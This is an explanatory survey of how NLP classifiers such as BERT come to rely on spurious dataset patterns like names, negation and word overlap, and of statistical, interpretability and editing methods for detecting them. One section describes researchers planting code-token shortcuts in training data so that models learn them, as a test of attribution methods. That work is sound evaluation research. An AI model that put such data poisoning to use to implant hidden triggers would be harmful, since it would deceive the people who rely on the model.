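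Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether BERT could identify Quora questions that mean the same thing. Changing a name in both questions should not affect the answer, but it changed BERT's prediction in 11.8% of cases. When the name was changed in only one question, making the two different, BERT still labelled them as equivalent in 35.1% of cases. It made the same error on 30.0% of pairs in which one question had been rewritten except for its first word and names. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on names. That fits the errors on the rewritten pairs, but a model that relied on names should have labelled the questions as different when a name changed in only one of them. Word overlap explains that failure better, since the two questions still shared nearly all their other words.

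## Finding suspect words in a dataset

Testers could probe names, negation and word overlap because they already suspected them. Counting how often each word occurs with each label can reveal suspect words that nobody had thought of, and it requires only the labelled texts. A hypothesis-only model can show that a dataset contains clues to the label, but not what they are.

### Why rare words top the list

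Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the score that Gururangan and colleagues used, can also take this form:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

Each label makes up about a third of SNLI, so a word's PMI with a label is the logarithm of three times the label's share among the pairs with the word. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found "nobody" in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs in the training data. Contradiction's share is therefore 99.5%, and the PMI is 1.09 with natural logarithms. But if a misspelling occurs only once, in a contradiction, the share is 100% and the PMI is 1.10, so the misspelling ranks above "nobody".

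Adding 100 to every count, as Gururangan and colleagues did, fixes this. The misspelling's score drops to 0.007, but the score for "nobody" drops only to 1.02. The number 100 is arbitrary, however, and changing it affects the scores of moderately rare words. A word whose 15 occurrences are all in contradictions scores 0.09 with 100 added and 0.51 with 10 added.

### A test that accounts for frequency

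Gardner and colleagues replaced the arbitrary number with a significance test, based on the z-statistic described earlier:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is one third in SNLI. The denominator is the standard error, roughly how far p̂ would typically be from p₀ if the word had no link to the label. For "nobody", p̂ − p₀ is 0.661 and the standard error is 0.0097, so z is about 68.

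| Word | Occurrences | Share with the label (%) | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5 | 1.09 | 68 |
| Common word, slight imbalance | 100,000 | 35 | 0.05 | 11 |
| Rare word, strong imbalance | 10 | 60 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Misspelling | 1 | 100 | 1.10 | 1.4 |

For a single word tested at the 1% level, a z of 2.33 would be enough to flag it. But SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and about 280 of them would pass that test for a given label by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Dividing 0.01 by 28,000 gives about 0.00000036, which corresponds to a z of about 5.

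"Nobody" and the common word pass easily. The rare word fails, because six or more of ten occurrences would have a given label about 8% of the time by chance. The share a word needs in order to pass depends on how often it occurs:

| Occurrences | Share needed (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 35.7 |
| 100,000 | 34.1 |

The test can't flag a word that occurs fewer than 13 times, even if the word always appears in texts with the same label. So it can detect a slight imbalance in a common word, but it misses most rare words, including many names.

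This gap is serious because a model can learn from a name that the test would miss. In the GPT-2 experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, the model learned to rely on names that each appeared in only about 25 film reviews and matched the label 80% of the time. With two labels, that gives a z of 3.

Conversely, a word with a high z can be a weak clue. The common word in the first table raises the probability of its label only from 33.3% to 35%, which would justify a weight of about 0.07 in a logistic model, compared with 5.9 for "nobody".

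Serrano and colleagues left out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "to") when they listed the 50 words most associated with each SNLI label, because their frequency gives them high z-statistics. The remaining words include "moon", "pizza" and "desert" for contradiction, and "siblings", "birthday" and "owner" for neutral. However, this filter can remove real clues, since "for", "to" and "there" are stop words whose imbalances fit known habits of SNLI's writers.

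### What can distort the counts

The z-test treats every occurrence as independent, but a worker who likes a phrase may use it hundreds of times. If the common word's 100,000 occurrences came in groups of four, with one label per group, they would provide only as much evidence as 25,000 independent occurrences, and z would fall from 11 to 5.6.

In SNLI and MultiNLI, counting words in premises and hypotheses separately makes it easier to see which words are linked to a label. Each premise is paired with one hypothesis per label, so a word in the premises occurs almost equally often with each label. If half of a word's occurrences are in premises, and half of its occurrences in hypotheses are labeled neutral, only 42% of its occurrences overall are labeled neutral.

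Serrano and colleagues measured the average imbalance of words that occurred at least 100 times, counting both sentences in each pair together. For these words, a label's share differed from an even split by an average of 5.7 percentage points in SNLI and 2.2 in MultiNLI. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 2.2 points for a word that occurs in 300 pairs, so much of the MultiNLI figure may be noise.

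Larger datasets make weaker imbalances detectable. When Gardner and colleagues tested a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words passed the significance threshold than in the full dataset. A word with a z-score of 8 in the full dataset would have a z-score of about 4 in the sample.

### Patterns larger than a word

Counting single words can't reveal that changing "man" in the premise to "woman" in the hypothesis predicts contradiction, since either word alone may be uninformative. Counting every pair of words could reveal this, but it would also include many unrelated pairs.

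In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) had a program learn a grammar from each dataset. Each rule in the grammar has a probability and expands a symbol into words or further symbols. The program adjusts these probabilities to make the training sentences as likely as possible, without using the labels. Words and phrases that occur in similar positions tend to end up under the same symbol. For sentence pairs, a single tree generates both sentences. Its leaves are pairs such as "man/woman", or an empty slot paired with "tall" when the hypothesis adds that word.

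The researchers then scored each phrase or aligned pair of phrases by its mutual information with the label:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) · log [ p(y, z) / (p(y) · p(z)) ]

Z records whether the pattern is present, Y is the label, and the sum covers every combination of the two. This is the average PMI, weighted by how often each combination occurs, so a pattern that occurs only once scores close to zero. In a dataset of SNLI's size, knowing whether "nobody" is present provides about 0.007 bits of information about the label, compared with about 0.0002 bits for the common word in the first table. Knowing the label itself would provide 1.58 bits.

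Finally, they grouped high-scoring patterns by symbol and most common label. The table shows some of the groups. IMDb contains film reviews, and QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora.

| Dataset | Pattern | Examples | Texts | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Names | Steven Seagal, Uwe Boll | 174 | Negative (95.5%) |
| IMDb | Names | Walter Matthau, James Stewart | 751 | Positive (88.6%) |
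| IMDb | Ratings | 4/10, 3/10 | 429 | Negative (96.8%) |
| IMDb | Lengths of time | 90 minutes, 2 hours | 1,412 | Negative (76.7%) |
| SNLI | Opposite subject | man/woman, dog/cat | 1,235 | Contradiction (91.1%) |
| SNLI | Added adjective | tall, sad | 1,945 | Neutral (72.1%) |
| QQP | Shared topic | New Year, World War | 2,179 | Same meaning (82.9%) |

Grouping rare names helps because each name may occur too seldom to pass a z-test, while 174 reviews with the same kind of name provide much more evidence. But the percentages are probably too high, because Friedman and colleagues selected and measured the patterns on the same training data. Suppose many names each occur in three reviews and have no link to sentiment. If you group them by the label each name appears with most often, about 75% of the reviews in each group will still have that group's label. Measuring the patterns on data not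 used to select them would remove this effect.

The method is also slow for long sentences. The computation for a pair grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies it by 64. Friedman and colleagues therefore used only pairs whose lengths multiplied to less than 225, which covered about 80% of SNLI and 70% of QQP. Using a single tree also means assuming that the two sentences have similar structures, which suits SNLI better than datasets with freer rewording.

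Ravuru and Srivastava avoid this restriction by having a language model propose patterns as short pieces of code, which a program can check against every text.

### Comparing datasets

Wang and colleagues separated shortcuts from genuine clues by comparing words' importance across domains. "Spielberg" may predict praise in film reviews but won't help with restaurant reviews, while "terrible" should work in both. They measured a word's importance by the attention it receives in a fine-tuned BERT model, so their method depends on a model as well as the data, but the same comparison could use word counts.

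They scaled the importance scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one dataset's scores from the other's. Words with a large difference became suspects. Finally, they replaced each suspect with synonyms and kept the suspects whose replacement changed the model's accuracy most. Three annotators judged whether each of the 50 top-ranked words determined the sentiment of sample sentences. Words that didn't were counted as shortcuts. The table shows the percentage of shortcuts after each step.

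| Reviews | Importance only (%) | After comparison (%) | After synonym test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST2) | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Kitchen goods (Amazon) | 78 | 100 | 100 |

The comparison alone barely helped with the film reviews, partly because genuine clues can also be specific to one subject. "Delicious" is praise for a restaurant but rarely appears in film reviews, so its scores closely resemble those of a shortcut.

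The opposite error occurs when both datasets contain the same shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava object that the method requires a dataset without the shortcut, which is hard to find when datasets are annotated the same way. Negation predicts contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so comparing the two would make that correlation look genuine.

The choice of comparison dataset can determine which artefacts are found. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) trained hypothesis-only models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on other datasets. The clues learned from both also helped predict labels in SICK. But in JOCI, SNLI's clues were almost useless, and MultiNLI's pointed to the wrong labels. A comparison with JOCI could therefore expose artefacts that would not show up in a comparison with SICK.

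### Searching for unexpected concepts

A correlation may involve a property such as sarcasm or an academic tone, which no fixed word or phrase captures. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, search for such correlations using the internal vectors of a language model, in their case Llama 3.3 70B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts each vector x into a much longer vector a, and then reconstructs x from it:

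a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Training penalises nonzero entries in a, so only a few are active for any token. Each entry then tends to be active for one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. Another language model writes a description of each entry after comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't. The autoencoder used here has about 61,500 described concepts. A concept counts as present in a text if any token activates it.

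Jiang and colleagues then look for concepts that occur in the same texts unusually often. They use normalised PMI, which divides the PMI of two concepts by −log p(both) and so ranges from −1 to 1. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they keep only pairs whose descriptions have dissimilar meanings.

To test the method, researchers hid ten artificial texts of one kind at a time among 990 texts from the Pile, a large collection of writing used to train language models. One kind was Croatian text full of emojis, another discussed the rules of baseball in slang, and a third expressed conservative economic views in an academic tone. The method recovered all the planted correlations. A language model prompted to list correlations in the texts sometimes found them, but its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

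The method also recovered the planted correlations in a larger test with 10,000 texts. For comparison, a language model examined ten batches of 1,000 texts and could list up to ten correlations per batch. The table shows in how many of the ten batches the model found a planted correlation, for each share of artificial texts.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
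| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The setup of the comparison favours the autoencoder. At 0.2%, a batch contained only about two artificial texts, and the language model could report only ten correlations. The researchers searched the autoencoder's results for keywords related to what they had planted, and even counted "Russian" as a match for Croatian. The test therefore shows that the right pairs were among the results, but a person who didn't know what to look for might have overlooked them.

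Normalised PMI can give inflated scores to pairs of rare concepts, just as PMI can for rare words. Two concepts that occur together in one text and nowhere else get the maximum score of 1. With nearly 1.9 billion possible pairs, many high scores could be coincidences unless researchers set a minimum frequency or test for significance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines sparse autoencoders with statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

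Without using the toxicity labels, Jiang and colleagues found that offensive language occurred unusually often with concepts related to race, gender and religion in 5,000 comments from CivilComments. Researchers can also compare concepts directly with labels. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that did this for texts written by people or by AI. One concept that predicted whether a person or an AI wrote a text responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation.

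The results depend on which concepts the autoencoder has learned. It may have a concept for film directors but none for Spielberg, in which case reviews that mention him would be pooled with reviews that mention less admired directors. Counting words is better for finding a single name.

### From suspect to shortcut

None of these scores can determine whether a classifier should use a pattern. Gardner and colleagues also applied their test to sentences in which a phrase could belong to a verb or a noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". After the verb "have", a phrase starting with "of" almost always belongs to the noun. They don't count this very strong correlation as an artefact, because English grammar requires it in all but archaic or unusual sentences.

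A rating such as "10/10" in a film review expresses the reviewer's opinion, as "amazing" does, so whether a model should use it depends on the model's purpose.

The counts also don't measure how much a model relies on a pattern. In SNLI, 76.9% of pairs with opposing adjectives such as "black" and "white" are contradictions, and 72.1% of pairs with an added adjective such as "tall" are neutral. Friedman and colleagues edited examples so that each pattern suggested the wrong label. For instance, they paired a premise about two black dogs with a hypothesis about dogs playing with a white ball. BERT followed the misleading pattern in 71.1% of cases for opposing adjectives but 45.6% for added ones. A case counted as an error if any of its edited versions misled the model, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

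Two models can also respond differently to the same data. Serrano and colleagues tested whether models were more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than with an unusual one. They used QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. For three fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, the evidence for this difference was weak, with p-values of 0.006, 0.024 and 0.053. For a smaller network without pre-training, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶⁰. The p-values don't measure the size of the difference, but the word counts were the same for both kinds of model, so they could not have predicted the contrast.

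## Testing whether a trained model uses a suspect word

Developers have to test a classifier itself to find out whether it relies on a suspect word. They often start with attribution methods such as LIME, which score the words in a single text.

These methods can disagree completely. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four of them to a BERT sentiment classifier's prediction for one film-review sentence. One method gave "Eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the model relied on famous names could not have used these scores to check.

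### Scoring the words in a prediction

Leave-one-out deletes a word and measures how far the predicted label's probability falls. Feng and colleagues used this drop as the importance score for input reduction. Because the classifier may handle the broken sentence badly, some researchers instead fill the gap with words predicted by BERT and average the classifier's probabilities, weighting each word by its probability under BERT. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that this gives easily predicted words a score near zero, however much the classifier relies on them. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a 98% probability in that position. If the classifier's probability is 0.90 with "stepping" and 0.50 with any other word, the average is 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.892, so "stepping" scores only 0.008. "Spielberg"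 could also score near zero when it follows "Steven".

Gradient methods score tokens without changing the text. They calculate how quickly a label's score changes as each number in a token's vector changes, then combine these slopes into one score per token. Gradient length, √(g₁² + g₂² + …), measures how sensitive the prediction is to the token, but not which label the token supports. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the token's vector and adds up the products, so a token's score can be negative. Integrated gradients averages the slopes over many steps between an uninformative baseline and the real text. It does this because a confident model's output can be so flat at the real text that the slopes there are almost zero.

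LIME, which Du and colleagues used on the Chinese question pairs, repeatedly hides about half the words at random, so it can detect a word whose effect appears only when other words are missing. It requires hundreds or thousands of runs of the classifier per text, and its inputs are even less like ordinary language than those of leave-one-out.

### Planting a shortcut to compare the methods

Comparing the methods fairly requires a model that is known to rely on particular words. Researchers often instead remove the top-scored words and measure how fast the model's confidence falls, but Pham and colleagues showed that this favours whichever method alters the text in the same way as the test does. On film reviews, leave-one-out beat the version that uses BERT's guesses when they deleted words, but lost to it when they replaced the words with BERT's guesses.

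Bastings and colleagues got round this by planting shortcuts. They took short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and enlarged each dataset by 20%. Every added text was a copy of an existing one with new code tokens inserted, and these tokens alone determined its label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one code token means "positive" and another means "negative".
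- Token in context: the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a further code token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The researchers then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts whose labels depended only on the code tokens, every model scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The code tokens are therefore the words that mattered in these texts.

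The table shows the percentage of top-scored tokens that were part of the shortcut, averaged over the three datasets. For a two-token shortcut, only the two top-scored tokens count. The results are for BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text token by token. Each method uses one of its better settings.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
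|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 99 | 95 | 99 | 77 | 51 | 53 |
| LIME | 99 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 78 | 77 |
| Integrated gradients | 80 | 57 | 60 | 100 | 78 | 86 |
| Gradient times input | 43 | 45 | 43 | 100 | 60 | 87 |

Gradient length, the simplest method, found nearly every planted token in BERT. It was the worst method for the LSTM, and when a shortcut consisted of two tokens, it typically found only one. Gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but missed more than half of them in BERT. Results for one kind of model are therefore a poor guide to results for another, and a method that finds single words may still miss combinations.

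Small choices in how a method is set up also affect its results. Averaging the slopes instead of taking the length of the slope vector lets positive and negative slopes cancel out, and it cut the method's precision on BERT to between 34% and 46%. LIME improved a lot when Bastings and colleagues raised the number of variants per text from 100 to 1,000, but hardly at all beyond that.

The 99% figure is a best case, because a planted token determines the label by itself. "Spielberg" is imperfectly correlated with positive sentences, and the positive sentences it appears in all contain opinion words too, so its contribution should be smaller and harder to find. A ranking also always has a top word, even if the model has learned no shortcut. High scores can suggest which words to test next, but they can't show that a model would fail without those words.

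### Two copies of a model, two rankings

Retraining a model can also change its scores. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of transformers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers. Using only the texts that both copies labeled the same way, they listed the top-scored quarter of the tokens from each copy, then divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one.

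Averaged over four datasets and four kinds of transformer, this overlap was 68% for gradient length and 56% for integrated gradients. An overlap of 56% means the two lists share about 72% of their tokens. Random lists would share 25%, which is an overlap of 14%, so the scores are far from arbitrary. But a word in one copy's top quarter could easily be missing from the other copy's top quarter.

Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained model with a version whose final layers had random weights. For gradient length, the overlap was 69%, no lower than between two trained copies. The overlap was much lower only for KernelSHAP, which like LIME hides random subsets of words. It was 29%, compared with 65% between two trained copies.

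This result may be consistent with the planted-shortcut test, where gradient length did so well on BERT. The version with random final layers kept the rest of the trained model, including the layers that turn tokens into a vector for the whole text. A token that strongly affects that vector will have a long gradient whatever the final layers do with the vector. Gradient length may therefore find a token that dominates the text, as a planted one does, but be a poor guide to which ordinary words support the label.

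Some of the disagreement between trained copies may also reflect real differences in which words they use. A favourable review usually contains several words of praise, and two models can reach the same label through different ones. Small changes to the text can also change which words rank as most important. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) gives an example in which "Love" drops from first to third in importance, behind "Classical" and "Music", after a perturbation of the input.

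### Accuracy when a word has its unusual label

Serrano and colleagues used a test on QNLI that doesn't require scoring words. They compared model accuracy on texts where a word has its usual label, the one it occurs with most often in training, and texts where it has an unusual one. A model that relies on the word should be more accurate on the texts with the usual label.

A permutation test shows whether the difference could be due to chance. Suppose 20 test texts contain a word, 15 with its usual label and 5 with another. The model gets 14 of the 15 right but only 2 of the 5, so it makes 4 errors in total. If those errors were spread at random over the 20 texts, the chance of at most one landing among the 15 would be:

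p = [C(5,4) + 15 · C(5,3)] / C(20,4) = 155/4,845 ≈ 0.03

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of n. The test needs no new or edited texts, and the test data can have the same imbalance as the training data.

Serrano and colleagues pooled their 50 top words for each label and ran one test per model. Pooling avoids the problem of testing many words separately, though a text containing two of the words can be in both groups. They tested three training runs of a large version of RoBERTa on each dataset, and one LSTM without pre-training.

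| Dataset | RoBERTa, three runs | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵, 1.1 × 10⁻²³, 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ |
| QQP | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶, 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰, 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ |
| QNLI | 0.0057, 0.024, 0.053 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

Chance clearly doesn't explain the SNLI and QQP results, even for RoBERTa.

A low p-value shows that accuracy differs between the two groups, but the words may not be the reason. SNLI's premises describe photos, which rarely reveal anyone's preferences, so a hypothesis with "favorite" is nearly always neutral. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the few exceptions may be poor examples. If some have doubtful labels, a model will do worse on them even if it ignores the word. The pooled test also can't identify which words are responsible. That requires changing a word while keeping the correct label the same.

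### From a rule in code to an edited text

UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates the whole process from finding suspects to editing them out. For MultiNLI, it starts with 5,000 training pairs. GPT-4o reads them in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that is either true or false for any pair, such as:

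`any(w in hypothesis.split() for w in ['no', 'none'])`

This line is true if "no" or "none" appears as a separate word in the hypothesis. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs any code that doesn't match. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 candidates remained.

The statistical filter then runs every pattern on all 5,000 pairs. It uses 70% of the pairs to test whether each pattern is linked to a label, with a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. The odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, must be at least 1.5. The link must also appear in the other 30%. UNMASK ranks the remaining patterns by odds ratio, by how many of the label's examples they cover and by how often they predict the right label, and keeps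 the top ten.

Before editing anything, UNMASK runs a screen loosely like the permutation test. It takes pairs that contain the pattern but whose correct label is not the one associated with it, and checks whether the model still predicts the associated label unusually often. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten patterns.

For the main test, GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without being given the intended label, and if the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again. In one example, the premise describes temples in Nepal that take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies that they do "because no one knows this construction style". The rewritten hypothesis says the temples cannot use the form because the style is unknown, which still contradicts the premise.

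UNMASK then averages the change in the model's probability over the n pairs of originals and edits:

shift = (1/n) · Σ [ p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair) ]

The test counts a pattern as used if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01. A full run on MultiNLI, including the edits, cost about $10 in language model fees.

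By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and each model used the same patterns in all three training runs. The drops in the table are evidently BERT's, since Ravuru and Srivastava reported drops of less than 3 points for RoBERTa on the three patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Drop (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
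| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all the words in the pair shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
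| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| Opposing words such as "all" and "none" in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
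| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

Word overlap has some of the weakest links to a label but the largest effects on BERT. Overall, the order of the odds ratios is almost the reverse of what a developer might expect.

Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but the last row, which they take as proof, is weak evidence for this. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation words did. Negation passed because its test had 421 pairs, while this pattern had only 27, and by the paper's estimate a test that small had a 34% chance of detecting such an effect. RoBERTa's result for "there is" followed by "no" is more convincing because the test had 78 pairs and showed no sign of an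 effect (p = 0.91).

### How far to trust the edits

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, 50 from MultiNLI and 50 from CivilComments. The correct label stayed the same in 45 of the MultiNLI edits and 49 of the CivilComments edits. MultiNLI's failure rate of one in ten could distort an average. If the model's probability correctly fell from 0.9 to 0.1 in those cases, they alone would lower the average by 8 points, as much as the whole effect for negation. The true distortion is probably smaller, because the failures were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely".

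An edit can also remove too little. The code's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the rewritten temple hypothesis counts as free of negation. If "cannot" affects BERT's predictions as "no" does, edits like this make BERT's reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

Other edits remove too much. When a pair contains several of the patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them together, and the temple edit removed four. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each drop as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. They also accept that no edit can keep everything else in the text constant. The models saw the original pairs in training, so rewording alone might lower the models' confidence. Any such effect could be measured with edits that reword a pair but keep the pattern.

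On CivilComments, UNMASK confirmed all ten of its patterns for both models. Six contain words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points in a typical BERT run. These figures are inflated because patterns were removed together, so an edit may take out an insult along with the identity word. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, every pattern except interjections still passed for BERT.

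The pattern with the largest drop, 67 points, consists of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are good evidence that a comment is toxic, so a confirmed pattern is not necessarily a shortcut.

### Why the sentiment result doesn't clear "Spielberg"

UNMASK confirmed no shortcuts in sentiment classification. It found ten patterns in SST2's film-review sentences and ten in IMDb's full reviews, and had enough texts to test five of the SST2 patterns and eight of the IMDb patterns. Removing the patterns lowered BERT's probability of the associated label by only 0.3 points on SST2 and 0.7 points on IMDb. These results come from a single training run.

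All the patterns are lists of words and phrases that express an opinion, such as "terrific" and "perfect" or "stupid" and "crap". Ravuru and Srivastava say in one place that the model has learned to ignore these words, but the test can't show that. The edit has to keep the sentiment, so a review that loses "excellent" must still praise the film in other words. A nearly unchanged probability shows that BERT recognises the other praise as well, and BERT probably still uses "excellent" when it is present.

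Neither list contains a director's or actor's name, so the result provides no evidence about names. The search could easily have missed them, because the first statistical test requires a word to appear in at least five texts. A name as rare as the ones GPT-2 learned to rely on in the experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues would appear in only three or four of the texts used for that test.

A developer who already suspects a particular name can skip the search and swap that name for others, as in an invariance test. If the developer averaged the change in predicted probability, instead of counting changed labels as CheckList does, the test would also detect a name that makes the model more confident without changing its label.

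Names can be written as code, but Ravuru and Srivastava point out that a topic or a style of writing can't, so their system will never propose either.

### Looking for concepts inside the classifier

Sparse autoencoders don't need a rule written in code. Jiang and colleagues applied one to a general language model's vectors to search datasets for unexpected concepts. In 2026, other researchers used the technique on the vectors of trained classifiers, where the entries should reflect distinctions the classifier itself makes.

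Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a BERT model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their autoencoder expands each token's 768-number vector into 6,144 entries, at most eight of which can be active. For each entry, their tool collects the articles that activate it and counts the model's correct and incorrect predictions on them. A user can then find, for example, which entries are most common in technology articles that the model misclassifies as business news.

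Some entries had a clear meaning, such as sports statistics, hostages or Nintendo's game consoles. Others were less clear, such as one that responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle but also weakly to "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. Five doctoral students who tried the tool generally liked it, though some doubted the quality of the entries. For some entries with high error rates, some students also couldn't tell from the short extracts whether the model or the label was wrong. Kerrigan and colleagues note that their rankings show correlations with the model's predictions, not causes.

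In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to distinguish academic peer reviews written by people from those written by AI. They then trained autoencoders on four of its layers. Another language model described each autoencoder entry, then predicted from the description alone how strongly different texts would activate it. The researchers kept the entries whose descriptions passed this check and fitted a logistic model to them.

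They then set one entry at a time to zero and measured the change in the logit. The table shows some of the entries with the largest effects. A positive effect means that the entry counts towards "AI".

| Entry responds to | Effect on logit | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thorough" | +0.99 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "potential" | +0.52 | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "see", pointing the reader elsewhere | −0.84 | 42,744 | 755 |
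| "seem" or "seems", giving an opinion | −0.81 | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | −0.75 | 45,779 | 30 |

An effect of 0.99 is enough to raise a review's probability of being AI-written from 50% to 73%, so a person who calls an experiment "thorough" is more likely to be falsely accused of using AI. It is debatable whether that makes the word a shortcut. Dugan and colleagues argue that a detector may be right to use a quirk that AI systems show consistently in all kinds of writing. But nearly every classifier they trained on the peer reviews was close to perfect, which they take as a sign that this dataset contains spurious clues.

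The effects are those of the logistic model, which replaces the top of the fine-tuned network. They suggest what the original network relies on, but that network could combine the same information differently. The descriptions can also mislead. In an informal check, about half matched their entries almost exactly, while the others tended to be too broad. An entry that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello" might be described as "the word Tom".

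## Reducing reliance on shortcuts, and what it costs

Developers who find that a classifier relies on a shortcut can change the training data or how the model learns from it. Changing the data seems simpler, since a model is less likely to rely on a word that no longer predicts a label.

### Reweighting the examples

Serrano and colleagues tried to balance thousands of words at once without writing or deleting any text. They gave each training example a weight, so that an example with twice the average weight counts twice as much in the loss. With K labels, they searched for weights that came as close as possible to this condition for every word and every label:

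(total weight of texts with the word and the label) / (total weight of texts with the word) = 1/K

They included every word that occurred at least 100 times, which in SNLI meant 3,866 words. The condition is hard to meet for a word like "nobody", which occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs. Those 13 would need two thirds of the total weight, so each would have to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. This would also increase the weight of all the other words in those pairs.

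The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between a label's share and an even split. The last two columns are for 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words, which the reweighting did not try to balance.

| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
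| QQP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| MultiNLI | 2.2 | 8.4 | – | – |

Reweighting made MultiNLI less balanced, so the researchers dropped that dataset. They retrained RoBERTa on the other three and repeated their permutation test, which checks whether a model is more accurate when words have their usual labels. Validation accuracy changed by only about a point. The evidence of bias weakened but remained very strong on SNLI (p-values of at most 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴) and QQP (at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵). It disappeared on QNLI, where it was already weak. Networks without pre-training stayed strongly biased on all three datasets, so pre-training can't be the only source of the remaining bias.

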